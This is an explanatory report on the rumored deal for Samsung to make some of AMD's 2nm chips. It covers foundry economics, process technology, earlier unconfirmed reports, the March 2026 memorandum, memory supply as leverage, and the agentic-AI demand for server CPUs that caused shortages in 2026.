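# The reported AMD–Samsung deal for 2nm chips

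## How AMD gets its chips made and what 2nm means

In May 2026 South Korean media reported that Advanced Micro Devices (AMD), an American company that designs processors for PCs, servers and AI data centres, was close to an agreement for Samsung Electronics to make some of its 2nm chips. SamMobile (2026), a news site that covers Samsung, relayed the report in English on 7 May and wrote that AMD might soon sign. By early December 2026 neither company had announced a contract for AMD processors, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) still made AMD's most advanced processors.

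### Designers and foundries

AMD designs chips but owns no factory to make them. Like Nvidia, Apple and Qualcomm, it is a "fabless" company, meaning it pays another company, called a foundry, to manufacture its designs. Companies use foundries because a factory for the newest chips costs tens of billions of dollars and earns that back only if it runs close to full for years. Few designers could keep one that busy with their own products alone, but a foundry fills its factory with orders from many customers. Designers therefore depend on the foundry, and when orders exceed what it can make, they compete with one another for a share of the output.

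Some companies both design and manufacture chips. Intel, AMD's main competitor in PC and server processors, designs its own chips, makes many of them, and offers manufacturing to outside customers. Samsung designs and manufactures the Exynos processors for its phones, and its foundry business also makes chips for other companies.

TSMC had 75% of foundry revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to the market research firm Counterpoint Research (2026). Samsung came second with 6.4%, ahead of China's SMIC at 5%, Taiwan's UMC at 4% and the American company GlobalFoundries at 3%. In the second quarter, TSMC's revenue was nearly $40.2 billion, about twelve times Samsung's $3.26 billion, according to *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) by TrendForce, another research firm.

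These totals include many chips made with older technology, such as those that drive displays or regulate power. The choice of manufacturers for the newest processors is much narrower. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) describes a contest at 2nm between TSMC, Samsung and Intel. So if AMD wants a second 2nm manufacturer besides TSMC, its candidates are Samsung and Intel, which is AMD's chief rival.

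### From wafer to processor

A foundry starts with a wafer, a polished disc of silicon 300 mm across. Over several months, its machines print, etch and fill one layer of circuitry after another, repeating the same pattern across the wafer. A saw then cuts the wafer into rectangles called dies, each carrying one copy of the design.

A stray particle or a slightly misplaced layer can ruin a die, and yield is the share of dies that work. Customers usually pay per wafer rather than per working die, so a lower yield raises the cost of each working die. If two foundries get the same number of dies from a wafer but one has half the other's yield, it must charge half as much per wafer to match the other's price per working die. Low yield also wastes capacity, because the factory spends the same machine time on dies that end up as scrap, and this matters a good deal when capacity is scarce.

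Yield also depends on die size. A defect is more likely to land on a large die, so large dies fail more often than small ones made on the same process. The yield of a small phone chip therefore cannot be assumed for a big server chip.

AMD addressed this problem by splitting its larger processors into several small dies, called chiplets, which are joined in a single package. Its second-generation EPYC server processors, launched in 2019, had up to eight chiplets with the computing cores around a central die that handled memory and connections. TSMC made the chiplets on a 7nm process, and GlobalFoundries made the central die on an older 14nm process. A report that Samsung will make "an AMD chip" could therefore mean a whole processor or one piece of it.

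### What "2nm" names, and the transistor behind it

"2nm" is a trade name for a generation of chip manufacturing technology, which the industry calls a process or node. The number once tracked the size of a real feature on the chip, roughly the length of a transistor's gate, in nanometres (billionths of a metre). It no longer does, and in a 2nm process the spacing from one gate to the next is still tens of nanometres.

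By 2014, the names of chip processes were only loosely tied to physical size. In April of that year, Samsung and GlobalFoundries announced a shared 14nm process that would matter later in AMD's history. GlobalFoundries (2014) promised circuits up to 15% smaller in area than on the industry's 20nm technology. If 20 and 14 had been actual lengths, the area would have fallen by about half. The new process kept the wiring scheme of the 20nm generation, and its main change was a new kind of transistor.

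Each company also names its own processes. TSMC calls its first 2nm process N2. Samsung's is SF2, and the AMD reports concern a second version, SF2P. Intel's nearest equivalent is 18A. Processes with the same number can produce different chips, so engineers compare them by a circuit's power use, speed and area. Daniel Nenni, founder of the industry forum SemiWiki, considers the three competitive on those measures and gives TSMC the advantage in yield and customers' trust (Nenni (2026), in *AI Bottleneck Shifts to CPU… AMD Entrusts 2nm to Samsung*). His opinion is informed by following chip design projects closely, but he offers no measurements to support it.

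Being first to market doesn't settle much either, because a company can release a chip early and still lose too many dies to make it cheaply. According to TechInsights, Samsung and Intel both had 2nm-class products on the market in the first quarter of 2026: Samsung's Exynos 2600 phone processor and Intel's Panther Lake PC chips. The first device with a TSMC 2nm chip was not due until the third quarter. Yet in each of its first three quarterly reviews of 2026, Counterpoint Research named better yield on SF2 as what Samsung's foundry most needed.

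All three processes use the same basic type of transistor, called gate-all-around. A transistor is a switch. Current flows through a strip of silicon, the channel, and a voltage on a neighbouring electrode, the gate, turns the flow on or off. For decades the channel lay flat in the surface of the wafer with the gate on top of it. As channels got shorter, the gate had too little control over the current, and some leaked through the silicon underneath even when the switch was supposed to be off.

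The finFET, a transistor design that foundries adopted in the mid-2010s, has a thin vertical fin as its channel, with the gate wrapped around three sides. GlobalFoundries and Samsung advertised up to 20% more speed and 35% less power for their 14nm finFET process than for flat transistors at 20nm.

Gate-all-around transistors cover the remaining side by replacing the fin with a stack of thin horizontal silicon sheets, each completely surrounded by gate material. This gives the gate tighter control, which reduces leakage and lets the chip run at a lower voltage. Designers can also adjust the current through a transistor by making the sheets wider or narrower, whereas getting more current through a finFET means adding another whole fin. Gate-all-around transistors are harder to manufacture because the foundry has to grow alternating layers of two materials, etch one away without damaging the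 other, and then fill the tiny gaps between the sheets.

Samsung made this change with its 3nm process in 2022. TSMC kept finFETs at 3nm and switched only with N2. Samsung therefore has several more years of production experience with the new structure, though Shaik (2026), in *Samsung could get to make some of AMD's advanced chips*, describes "significant setbacks" at 3nm.

### How AMD gave up its factories

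AMD was founded in 1969 and made its own processors for most of its history. In 2009 it spun off its factories as a new company, GlobalFoundries, which came to be owned by an investment company of the Abu Dhabi government. A supply agreement required AMD to keep buying wafers from its former factories, and AMD had to pay for the right to buy elsewhere. Under one revision, AMD was to pay GlobalFoundries $100 million over 2016 and 2017, plus a quarterly payment for wafers it bought from rival foundries, according to a news item that readers quoted in 2016 in the SemiWiki discussion under *AMD Officially Diversifies 14nm Manufacturing With Samsung*.

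GlobalFoundries struggled to keep up with the leaders. It abandoned its own finFET process and licensed Samsung's, and its 2014 release describes the 14nm technology as "developed by Samsung and licensed to GF". In November 2015, GlobalFoundries and AMD announced their first working 14nm samples, which used 14LPP, the second version of Samsung's process, with about 10% more performance than the first (AnandTech's *GlobalFoundries and AMD Announce First 14nm FinFET Sample Production Success*). GlobalFoundries also used this Samsung-designed 14nm technology at its factory in New York State to make the first Ryzen processors, which restored AMD's standing against Intel in 2017.

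The licence also let AMD send the same finished layout file to either Samsung or GlobalFoundries, which had aligned their factories to allow this. Lisa Su, then a senior vice president at AMD and now its chief executive, welcomed the plan in the 2014 announcement. AMD cannot do the same with TSMC's N2 and Samsung's SF2 today. Each process has its own transistor models and layout rules, so a design drawn for one cannot be made on the other without extensive rework.

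In 2018 GlobalFoundries stopped developing a 7nm process and competing in the newest technology, and AMD took its 7nm designs to TSMC. AMD says in a filing quoted by the website PolicyRisk that it relies on TSMC for all its microprocessor and graphics wafers at 7nm or smaller. In May 2026 AMD announced that TSMC was increasing production in Taiwan of Venice, the sixth generation of EPYC and AMD's first 2nm product, and that TSMC's Arizona site would follow. GlobalFoundries kept the less demanding work, such as the central dies of the 2019 server processors. AMD still bought 12nm and 14nm wafers from it in 2025, according to AMD's annual report, *Form 10-K*.

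### Whether Samsung had made AMD chips before

Coverage of a possible deal has often presented it as a first, and two such accounts are inaccurate as worded. Shaik writes that AMD had never used Samsung's foundry for its logic chips, which compute rather than store data, and Nenni calls AMD "exclusive to TSMC".

In 2016, AMD disclosed $75 million of wafer purchases from GlobalFoundries for the second quarter. Analysts thought the sum was small, and one of them, Patrick Moorhead, asked AMD where it was making the rest of its chips (Fudzilla's *AMD cuddling up to Samsung*). AMD named GlobalFoundries and TSMC as its main manufacturers and added, "We have run some product at Samsung". Moorhead took this to mean real products and not just test chips. AMD did not say which products, how many, or whether it ever sold them, so the statement is weak evidence for anything beyond a trial. AMD also had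 the option of 14nm production at Samsung if it needed it, under Samsung's agreement with GlobalFoundries.

AMD's annual report for 2025 is a more reliable source. It lists Samsung, TSMC and UMC among the foundries that make AMD's programmable logic devices, which are chips whose circuits the buyer can configure after purchase. These are logic chips in the ordinary sense. AMD acquired the product line in 2022 when it bought the chip designer Xilinx, and the Samsung work most likely came with it, though the filing does not give its origin.

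There is no public record of Samsung making one of AMD's main processors or graphics chips in volume, and by AMD's own account, Samsung has not done so at 7nm or below. A 2nm order would be new in that sense, but it would not be AMD's first business with Samsung's foundry.

### Samsung's two businesses

Samsung is also one of the world's largest makers of memory chips, while TSMC does not sell memory. This matters to the deal because AI accelerators, the processors that train and run AI models, need high-bandwidth memory (HBM). HBM consists of stacked memory dies placed beside the processor. Only Samsung, its South Korean rival SK Hynix and the American company Micron make it in large quantities. Samsung (2026) describes itself as AMD's primary partner for HBM3E, the generation used in AMD's MI350X and MI355X accelerators.

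AMD wants scarce memory from Samsung, whose foundry is short of large customers, so Samsung has an obvious reason to link memory sales to foundry orders. In October 2026, Tom's Hardware's *AMD seeks 'broader partnership' with Samsung* cited a South Korean report that Samsung hoped to turn the memory relationship into foundry orders. Neither company has announced such a term.

Samsung's foundry also makes the base dies for its memory division's HBM4, the newest generation of HBM. A base die is the logic chip at the bottom of each HBM stack that connects the memory to the processor. TrendForce counts these dies among the orders that lifted the foundry's revenue in the second quarter of 2026. In November 2026, a South Korean newspaper reported that base dies for AMD would take up most of the planned output of Samsung's second plant in Taylor, Texas, but Samsung has not confirmed the order (Wang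 (2026), in *Samsung to reportedly make AMD, Nvidia HBM base dies*). Even if the report is correct, those dies are parts of memory stacks, so Samsung could make all of them while TSMC continued to make all of AMD's 2nm processors.

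## Earlier reports of a deal and the March 2026 memorandum

South Korean media had linked AMD with Samsung's foundry well before May 2026. In 2023 they reported an order for 4nm processors. In December 2025 they reported talks on 2nm chips, with a decision due within weeks. AMD and Samsung announced no contract in either case. In March 2026 the two companies signed a memorandum, mostly about memory, and their announcement contained one sentence about foundry work.

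### The 4nm order

At the start of 2023, the Taiwanese trade newspaper DigiTimes reported, as relayed by SamMobile (2023), that Samsung had secured AMD orders only at 14nm, for graphics chips and processors with built-in graphics. Samsung had failed to win any of the newer designs at 7nm, 6nm or 5nm, according to the report. DigiTimes expected TSMC and GlobalFoundries to remain AMD's main manufacturers until at least 2025.

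The 4nm story grew from a heavily redacted screenshot in a blog post, which HotHardware's *AMD Zen 5c Comes Into View With Codename Prometheus* described. In the screenshot, someone who seemed to work at AMD listed several manufacturing processes, including "Samsung 4nm". An engineer might list a process after working on a product, a test chip or a study that led to no product, so the entry showed at most that somebody at AMD had looked at it.

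In November 2023 the South Korean business outlet Chosun Biz reported that Samsung had won an order from AMD. Tom's Hardware's *Samsung lands orders for AMD's 4nm CPUs* relayed the story from DigiTimes. According to the report, AMD would split a design code-named Prometheus, based on its Zen 5c processor core, between two foundries, with Samsung making "basic" versions at 4nm and TSMC making more advanced ones at 3nm. Tom's Hardware doubted this because AMD usually gives products on different processes different code names. It suggested that, if the report was partly true, Samsung might be making I/O dies, the central dies of AMD's chiplet processors. Kim Yang-paeng of the Korea Institute for Industrial Economics and Trade, quoted in SamMobile (2023), was more cautious than the Tom's Hardware headline, describing what would follow "if Samsung successfully wins an order".

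The order's cancellation, like the order itself, was only rumored. In May 2025 Zuhair's *AMD Reportedly Ditches Samsung Foundry as Its Partner*, on the hardware site Wccftech, reported that AMD had dropped Samsung's 4nm process and would probably use TSMC's plant in Arizona, citing a tipster who posts online as Jukan. Other outlets repeated the report but disagreed about what AMD had cancelled. TrendForce's *AMD Reportedly Drops Samsung Foundry in Favor of TSMC’s 4nm Production* (2025) listed EPYC server processors, Ryzen processors with built-in graphics and Radeon graphics chips, which would be most of AMD's range. TweakTown's *AMD rumor* mentioned only the I/O dies for EPYC. TechNode's *AMD reportedly drops Samsung 4nm orders, moves to TSMC's Arizona fab* (2025) gave low yields at Samsung and American tariffs as the reasons. Both reasons are plausible, but the disagreement over the products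 suggests that none of these outlets had seen an order.

AMD's public remarks that spring were about TSMC. Lisa Su told reporters in Taipei that Taiwan remained very important to AMD's supply chain and that the company was expanding its work with TSMC in the United States (Lee, 2025, *AMD set to produce its CPU chip at TSMC plant in Arizona*, Reuters). That plan is equally consistent with AMD having cancelled a Samsung order and with AMD never having placed one.

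AMD's own statement that TSMC makes all its chips at 7nm and below is better evidence. TrendForce's *AMD Secures Samsung HBM4 for MI455X* (2026) notes that the statement dates from early 2026, so more than two years after the Chosun Biz report, Samsung was not making a 4nm processor for AMD. There may have been real talks, and perhaps test chips. But the 2023 report named a design, a process and a division of work between two foundries, and none of that detail was a reliable sign that AMD would buy anything. One case can't give a success rate for such reports, but it is a reason to give little weight to detail alone.

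### A decision due in January 2026

The 2nm reports began after Tesla chose Samsung in July 2025 to make its AI6 processor under a $16.5 billion contract. According to TrendForce, the South Korean outlet ebn later reported that Samsung was running sample tests with AMD on its SF2P process.

In December 2025, industry sources told the Seoul Economic Daily (Sedaily) that Samsung was in talks to manufacture AMD chips on SF2P, according to TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Nears 2nm Foundry Deal With AMD* (2025). Samsung would first put an AMD design on a multi-project wafer, a test wafer that carries designs from several customers, who share its cost. The companies would then test whether the chips met AMD's performance requirements and decide around January 2026 whether to sign a formal contract. The sources considered production highly likely.

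The January date depended on a test result, and some coverage omitted that condition. TweakTown's *Samsung Foundry in discussions with AMD to make next-gen EPYC 'Venice' CPUs* (2025) included it, quoting a translated Sedaily report that the companies would finalise the contract "after evaluating" the process. Farooqui (2025), writing for SamMobile, reported that the two companies were close to signing and mistakenly described the multi-project wafer as the way Samsung would produce AMD's processor. A shared wafer holds only a few copies of each customer's design, enough to measure but far too few to sell.

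Another outlet, Global Economic News, guessed that the chip was the server processor Venice. Building on that guess, it speculated that if Samsung could meet Venice's requirements, AMD might also split its consumer processors, including an upcoming Ryzen line code-named Olympic Ridge, between the two foundries.

Venice was an odd candidate because TweakTown had already described it in May 2025 as a chip for TSMC's 2nm process. Samsung could have made Venice only if AMD had designed part of it a second time, and AMD planned to sell it in systems due in late 2026. A later product, or a set of trial circuits never meant for sale, would better fit a test on a shared wafer.

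On 8 January 2026, The Asia Business Daily's *Securing AMD Chip Orders and Pursuing Qualcomm Deal* reported, citing industry sources, that Samsung was still "on the verge" of a 2nm order from AMD. But the same article also listed AMD among the companies reportedly already placing 2nm orders with Samsung.

Neither company had announced a contract by the end of January. That alone would prove little, since foundry customers sometimes keep orders private. But in March AMD and Samsung announced that they would discuss foundry work, wording they would have had little reason to use if they had just signed a manufacturing contract.

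### Lisa Su's visit and the memorandum

Su travelled to South Korea on 18 March 2026, her first official visit since becoming AMD's chief executive in 2014. A source with knowledge of the trip told Reuters that she would discuss extending cooperation from memory to foundry manufacturing (Yang, 2026, *AMD CEO Lisa Su to visit Samsung chip plant in South Korea*). The source expected her to meet Jun Young-hyun, who heads Samsung's chip division, and Han Jin-man, who runs its foundry business. Samsung declined to comment. Su revealed little when a reporter asked her that morning about further cooperation or a surprise announcement, answering "Yeah", according to The Asia Business Daily's *Asked About New Product News*.

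She then toured Samsung's chip complex at Pyeongtaek, south of Seoul, where she and Jun attended the signing of a memorandum of understanding (MOU), a statement of intent that normally commits neither side to buy or supply anything. That evening she dined with Samsung's chairman, Lee Jae-yong, at the group's guest house, where Han was among the executives who received her (The Asia Business Daily's *Lee Jae-yong Meets AMD CEO Lisa Su at Seungjiwon*). His presence makes it likely that foundry work came up, though Financial News' *Lee Jae-yong and Lisa Su forge ‘AI alliance’* (2026) says only that the two sides "are also believed to have discussed" it. The next day Su met the head of Samsung's phone and device division and told reporters that Samsung was "an excellent partner" (Financial News, 2026).

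AMD also signed a memorandum on AI infrastructure that day with the South Korean internet company Naver. Companies often sign such memorandums to mark an executive's visit.

AMD (2026) and Samsung (2026) published the same announcement of their memorandum. Most of it concerns high-bandwidth memory. The companies "will align on primary HBM4 supply" for the Instinct MI455X, AMD's next AI accelerator. "Primary" means that Samsung is the main supplier but not necessarily the only one. Agreeing to "align on" supply is a weaker commitment than placing an order, and the announcement contains no quantity, price or delivery schedule.

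It also covers DDR5, the ordinary memory used in servers, for Venice and for Helios, AMD's system that combines processors and accelerators in one rack. Venice appears in the announcement only because Samsung is to supply memory that works well with it. The announcement has nothing about who manufactures Venice, though anyone who had read in December that Samsung might make the processor could easily take its appearance here as confirmation.

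Foundry work gets a single sentence near the end. The two companies "will also discuss opportunities for foundry partnership", with Samsung as the possible manufacturer of future AMD chips. Taken literally, this means they had agreed to talk. Tom's Hardware's *AMD and Samsung ink memory supply memorandum for EPYC and Instinct products* pointed out that they named no process or chip. The "2nm" detail therefore comes from the earlier reports.

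The two executives' statements differ in a way that fits each company's interests. Jun listed "cutting-edge foundry and advanced packaging" among the things Samsung could offer AMD, alongside memory. Su praised Samsung's "leadership in advanced memory" and did not mention its foundry. Companies prepare press-release quotations carefully, but little can be concluded from an omission.

Some coverage described the memorandum as a firmer commitment than it was. Shaik wrote that AMD had "signed a contract" to use Samsung's HBM4. Reuters' *Samsung Elec and AMD sign MoU on AI memory, explore foundry partnership* (Yang, 2026) stayed closer to the text, reporting that Samsung "could provide" manufacturing services.

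### Memory in exchange for foundry orders

Chosun Biz explained that one sentence about foundry work by saying that Samsung was using its memory to win manufacturing orders from AMD. Summaries of the report differ on how firm the arrangement was. TrendForce wrote that the companies had not disclosed specific terms and that Samsung "may use HBM shipments as leverage" to gain part of AMD's production of advanced AI chips. Shaik, who got the report through Jukan, described the deal as already including a condition that Samsung would make a portion of AMD's chips in exchange for increasing the supply of HBM4.

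The reported product had also changed. Zuhair noted in *AMD Finally Secures Samsung’s HBM4 Supply Following NVIDIA’s Footsteps* that "advanced" AI chips suggested accelerators, whereas the earlier rumours had been about Venice. Chosun Biz was also the source of the 4nm story of 2023. Its new account may still be right, but it needs support from elsewhere, and the best available support is economic.

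An AI accelerator can't work without its memory. Tom's Hardware reported that the projected MI455X would have 12 stacks of HBM4, each 12 memory dies high, for 432 gigabytes in all, so each accelerator would need 144 working memory dies, plus a base die under every stack. AMD can't make up a shortage with ordinary server memory, because the accelerator is built around the very wide, short connections that HBM provides. If AMD gets a tenth fewer stacks than it planned for, it can finish a tenth fewer accelerators of that design, however many processor dies TSMC delivers.

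AMD had few HBM suppliers to choose from. Yang cited Counterpoint Research figures that put SK Hynix's share of the market at about 57% and Samsung's at about 22%, which leaves roughly a fifth for Micron and anyone else. AMD also depended on output that other buyers had not yet claimed. Nvidia had already placed large HBM orders, and Broadcom, which helps large technology companies design their own AI chips, was buying more, according to TrendForce.

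The manufacturers also could not quickly make enough HBM for everybody. Samsung planned to more than triple its HBM production in 2026 and to give over half of the increase to HBM4 (The Asia Business Daily's *Applying 4nm Process to HBM4, Wafer Evaluation Underway* (2026)). But HBM4 is difficult to build because the memory dies have to be thinner as stacks get taller, and they tend to warp. In June, Digital Today reported that the brokerage Hanwha Investment & Securities had found that all three memory makers had significantly lower yields on HBM4 than on the previous generation.

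Taller stacks make this worse, because one bad layer can ruin a stack. If each layer had a 98% chance of surviving assembly, for example, about 85% of 8-high stacks would work, but only about 78% of 12-high ones. AMD originally planned to use 12-high stacks throughout its MI400 series, which includes the MI455X. Digital Today reported that the series now also had 8-high versions, and linked such changes to memory supply. Samsung and SK Hynix had both warned that the wider memory shortage could last into 2027, according to ITPro's *AMD and Samsung forge closer ties on AI memory, potential foundry deal* (2026).

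In February 2026, AMD had agreed to sell Meta up to $60 billion worth of AI chips over five years, and it had a similar agreement with OpenAI. If AMD was short a stack of memory, it could lose the sale of an accelerator worth many times as much, and some of the trust of a customer it had only just won in competition with Nvidia. AMD therefore had reason to offer more than the ordinary price for memory.

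Samsung was in a much stronger position, because other customers would buy the same memory at a high price if AMD refused its terms. Samsung could have just charged AMD more, but a foundry order was also attractive because its foundry was losing money. Park Yuak, an analyst at Kiwoom Securities, estimated the foundry's operating loss for the fourth quarter of 2025 at 448 billion won. An order from AMD would fill idle machines, and having AMD as a customer would help persuade other chip designers that Samsung's process was good enough.

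AMD would have to design a chip for Samsung's process and risk the chip being worse or late. The exchange makes sense for both companies if AMD expects to earn more from the additional accelerators than it would lose through the extra work and any problems with the chip. Tom's Hardware argued similarly in March that moving production to Samsung would be costly, but that AMD might accept the cost if it secured the memory. In the week of the memorandum, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced a foundry partnership with Samsung and praised Samsung's HBM4. This shows that a large customer can want both Samsung's foundry services and its memory, but it doesn't show that Samsung made one a condition of the other.

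### Objections to the account

The timing makes the bargain look less natural. AMD needed HBM4 for accelerators in 2026 and 2027, but a new AMD processor on Samsung's 2nm process would take years to design and test. Samsung would have to supply scarce memory first and wait for foundry orders that AMD could later reduce, postpone or drop, perhaps because the process had disappointed. To protect itself, Samsung would want minimum purchases or advance payment. Such terms belong in a binding contract, but the companies announced a memorandum in which they promised to hold talks.

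AMD was also a more valuable memory customer than the account implies. The South Korean outlet Edaily noted in December 2025 that when Samsung was struggling to sell HBM to Nvidia, it built up a strong HBM business with AMD instead. Samsung had less than half of SK Hynix's market share, so it had reason to keep that business even if AMD never hired it to make processors. That reason was somewhat weaker by March, because Samsung had by then won its first HBM4 supply deal with Nvidia.

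AMD did not depend on the higher speed that distinguished Samsung's memory. Samsung advertised up to 13 gigabits per second on each data connection, compared with 8 in the industry standard, but the MI455X runs its memory considerably slower than Samsung's maximum, according to Tom's Hardware. Slower stacks from another maker might therefore be enough, if AMD could get them. When Su returned to Seoul in October 2026, she met the head of SK Hynix on the same day as Samsung's executives (권 and 황 (2026), *AMD 리사 수, 삼성서 3시간16분…전영현과 'AI 동맹' 확대 논의*, on the South Korean site iNews24).

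Samsung's foundry makes the base dies for the company's HBM4 on a 4nm process, and every MI455X with Samsung memory would use 12 of these dies. TechInsights estimates that base dies account for around 15% of the cost of HBM4, according to Digital Today. This work weakens the idea that Samsung had to extract a processor order before a memory deal could help its factories, although it would not help fill Samsung's 2nm lines.

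Chosun Biz itself reported in October, as Tom's Hardware noted, that Samsung hoped to turn its memory sales to AMD into foundry orders. That report is harder to reconcile with a condition agreed in March, because if AMD had already accepted foundry orders as a condition of getting memory, Samsung would have had a commitment rather than a hope.

By November AMD had secured at least some memory under long-term agreements with suppliers it did not name, as it told analysts on its third-quarter earnings call (박 (2026), in *AMD "메모리 공급사와 장기계약"…삼성전자로 추정*, also for iNews24). The article presumed that Samsung was the largest of them. A few days earlier, Samsung had said that it had completed multi-year supply contracts with ten large customers and finished negotiating its HBM supply for 2027. If AMD was one of the ten, Samsung committed memory to it while no foundry contract for AMD processors was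 public. A private understanding could still link the memory supply to a foundry deal. But a looser version of the Chosun Biz account fits the record better, in which Samsung brings up foundry orders whenever AMD comes for memory, and AMD agrees to keep talking because it needs the memory.

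## Spring 2026: why processor makers ran short of manufacturing capacity

Reports of a 2nm deal resurfaced in May 2026. Edaily's explanation was that TSMC could not make enough central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose processors that run operating systems and ordinary software, to meet demand. It attributed the demand to "agentic AI", meaning AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps instead of answering one question.

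AMD's and Intel's results confirm that demand rose. The evidence is weaker for the claim that customers had already booked much of TSMC's most advanced capacity until after 2028.

### One agent task, step by step

Suppose a programmer asks an AI agent to fix a bug. The request first reaches an ordinary server, where a CPU checks the user's account, fetches the earlier conversation and puts the request in a queue. A second CPU, in the same machine as the accelerators, turns the text into numbers and passes them on. The accelerators then run the language model, which mostly involves multiplying large tables of numbers. An accelerator can do thousands of those multiplications at once.

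A chatbot would finish at about this point by showing its answer, but an agent's model produces an instruction, such as to search the program's code for a certain function. A CPU runs the search in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer where mistakes can't damage anything else. The results go back to the accelerators as text, the model writes a correction, and a CPU compiles the program and runs its tests. If a test fails, the error message goes back to the model and the cycle repeats. A hard bug can take dozens of rounds, and some agents try several corrections in parallel, each in its own sandbox.

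Compiling and testing suit a CPU because each step depends on the one before and the work keeps branching, which would leave most of an accelerator idle. The model still needs accelerators. On AMD's first-quarter earnings call in May, Lisa Su said that accelerators run the models and that agents "spawn more CPU tasks" as they work (AMD, 2026). She therefore expected most CPU sales for agents to come on top of accelerator sales. Wheatley (2026) wrote in *AMD beats expectations as agentic AI sparks its data center revenue growth* that agents run much more efficiently on CPUs than on GPUs (graphics processing units, the usual kind of accelerator), but that is true only of the sandbox work, not of the model.

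AMD divides server CPUs into three groups, and the bug fix uses all of them. General-purpose servers handle accounts, websites and databases, and Su expected this market to grow by a low double-digit percentage. "Host nodes" feed data to accelerators. According to slides AMD showed in July, host nodes need fast cores and plenty of data connections, while sandboxes need as many cores as possible per watt. Su expected the CPUs that do agents' work to account for the largest share of growth in the server CPU market.

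### Processors per accelerator

Su said data centres had typically used one CPU for every four or eight accelerators. She saw the ratio moving closer to one to one, and could imagine CPUs outnumbering accelerators if there were enough agents, but said it was "very hard to call exactly". Intel had given similar figures in April. Futurum's *Intel Q1 FY 2026 Earnings Point to Agentic CPU Demand* (2026) summarised them as one CPU per eight accelerators for training models, one per four for running them, and near parity for agents. Intel's finance chief, David Zinsner, thought the ratio for agents might "even flip in the other direction a little bit", according to Wccftech's *Intel Just Had One Of Their Biggest Earnings Calls Ever* (2026).

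Both companies sell CPUs, and both offered these ratios as rough guides. A count of chips also doesn't show how many cores each chip has. AMD's fifth-generation EPYC processor, Turin, has up to 192 cores and Venice has up to 256, so a site that replaced Turin with Venice could run more sandboxes on the same number of processors.

Not every kind of customer had reached such ratios. In *Intel’s CEO Is ‘Disappointed’ It Couldn’t Meet ‘Strong’ CPU Demand* (Martin, 2026), an anonymous executive at an American company that builds systems with Intel chips said its business customers were not yet building data centres for agents that need one CPU per accelerator. The executive had not seen the shortages that Intel reported. The pressure came from hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, whose attitude the executive summed up as "I'll take everything you have", and a few such buyers can exhaust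 the supply.

### AMD's sales and forecasts

In November 2025 AMD expected the market for server CPUs to grow by about 18% a year, to around $60 billion in 2030. Six months later it expected growth of more than 35% a year, to over $120 billion. Su said AMD based the new figure on customers' longer-term forecasts and its own analysis of their workloads.

The speed of that revision helps explain the shortage. Chip designers order wafers months ahead and discuss capacity with their foundries years ahead. If AMD planned its 2026 supply around something like the November forecast, the capacity it had requested was far too small by May.

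| Quarter of 2026 | AMD server CPU revenue | AMD data centre revenue | Intel data centre revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | up more than 50% | $5.8 billion, up 57% | $5.1 billion, up 22% |
| Second | up more than 70% (forecast made in May) | more than doubled | $6.3 billion, up 59% |
| Third | more than doubled | $8.5 billion, up 97% | $7.3 billion, up 78% |

The percentages compare each quarter with the same quarter of 2025, and AMD's data centre revenue includes accelerators as well as CPUs.

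Su said that AMD's server revenue grew in the first quarter mostly because the company sold more chips, not because it raised prices. She expected the same for the rest of the year, with modest price rises to cover higher costs. AMD was working with suppliers to "meaningfully increase" its supply of wafers and its capacity for packaging and testing.

In August AMD reported second-quarter revenue of $11.5 billion, and Su said demand for EPYC was accelerating. Management raised its growth outlook, citing AI and server demand (Sharma (2026), in *AMD postQ*). In the third quarter, sales of server processors to cloud companies and to other businesses each more than doubled, exceeding AMD's forecast of just over 80% growth (Kovar (2026), in *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand*). AMD shipped its first Venice processors for revenue that quarter, but cloud companies were still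 mainly installing Turin. Su called early demand for Venice the strongest for any new EPYC generation.

On the same call, on 3 November, Su forecast that data centre CPU revenue would about double again in 2027 (Dina, 2026, *AMD earnings*). AMD expected total fourth-quarter revenue of about $17 billion, which would put it ahead of Intel for the first time.

AMD doubled its server sales in a year, mostly by shipping more chips, so it must have obtained many more wafers. It was still short of capacity because customers wanted even more chips. A second foundry would therefore give AMD a way to grow faster, but AMD could turn one down if its process was poor.

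### Intel's shortage

Intel makes its main server processors, the Xeon line, in its own factories, so TSMC's limits can't explain Intel's shortage. In *CEO/CFO Earnings Call Comments*, Tan and Zinsner (2026) said in April that demand exceeded supply in all of Intel's businesses, especially for Xeon. They said first-quarter revenue "would have been meaningfully higher" if Intel had had more chips to sell. Intel had even sold some "previously reserved inventory", which is stock a company has written down because it might not find a buyer.

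Three months later Lip-Bu Tan, Intel's chief executive, said demand was still outpacing the company's growing supply. According to *Intel CEO* (Kovar, 2026), he said the industry was short of advanced logic chips, wafers, memory and substrates (the small circuit boards inside a chip package).

On the third-quarter call on 29 October, Martin reported, Tan was "disappointed" that Intel had not met demand and gave three causes. The first was the yield of the Intel 3 process, used for current Xeon chips, and the time each wafer spent in the factory. The second was an industry-wide shortage of the advanced substrates Intel needs to package Xeon processors. The third was an explosion that month at an Intel plant in Israel, which killed two workers, shut the factory and reduced shipments of older 10nm server processors. Intel estimated the resulting loss of fourth-quarter revenue at about $300 million,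 according to AlphaSense's *Intel Corp Earnings* (2026), a summary of the call.

Intel's data centre revenue still rose 78%, its strongest growth in 15 years according to Xinhua's *Intel Q3 revenue rises 21 pct, net income falls 18 pct* (2026). Management expected industry-wide server CPU unit sales to grow by more than 30% in both 2026 and 2027, and faster if supply allowed. It thought the shortage could last into 2028. Intel also estimated that the server CPU market could grow from $40 billion to more than $200 billion in five years. That is about 38% a year, close to AMD's rate in May but from a larger starting figure.

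Intel's shortage gave AMD a chance to gain customers. A cloud company that can't get enough Xeon processors can buy AMD's EPYC processors, which run the same software, if AMD has any to sell. Zinsner told analysts in October that market share in 2027 would depend partly on which company had more supply. Extra wafers could therefore help AMD win customers who might stay for years.

But wafers from Samsung would not solve everything on Tan's list. AMD would also have to find enough substrates for any additional dies that a second foundry made.

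### What Venice needs

According to Saleem's *Samsung Foundry Has Apparently Won A 2nm CPU Order*, Venice has up to 256 cores on eight core chiplets of 32 cores each. That is consistent with the maximum of 512 threads in AMD's July slides, because each core can run two threads, or streams of instructions, at a time. The slides also list 2nm and 6nm silicon. Presumably the core chiplets are 2nm and the rest of the processor is 6nm. AMD's 2019 design also used a newer process for the core chiplets than for the rest.

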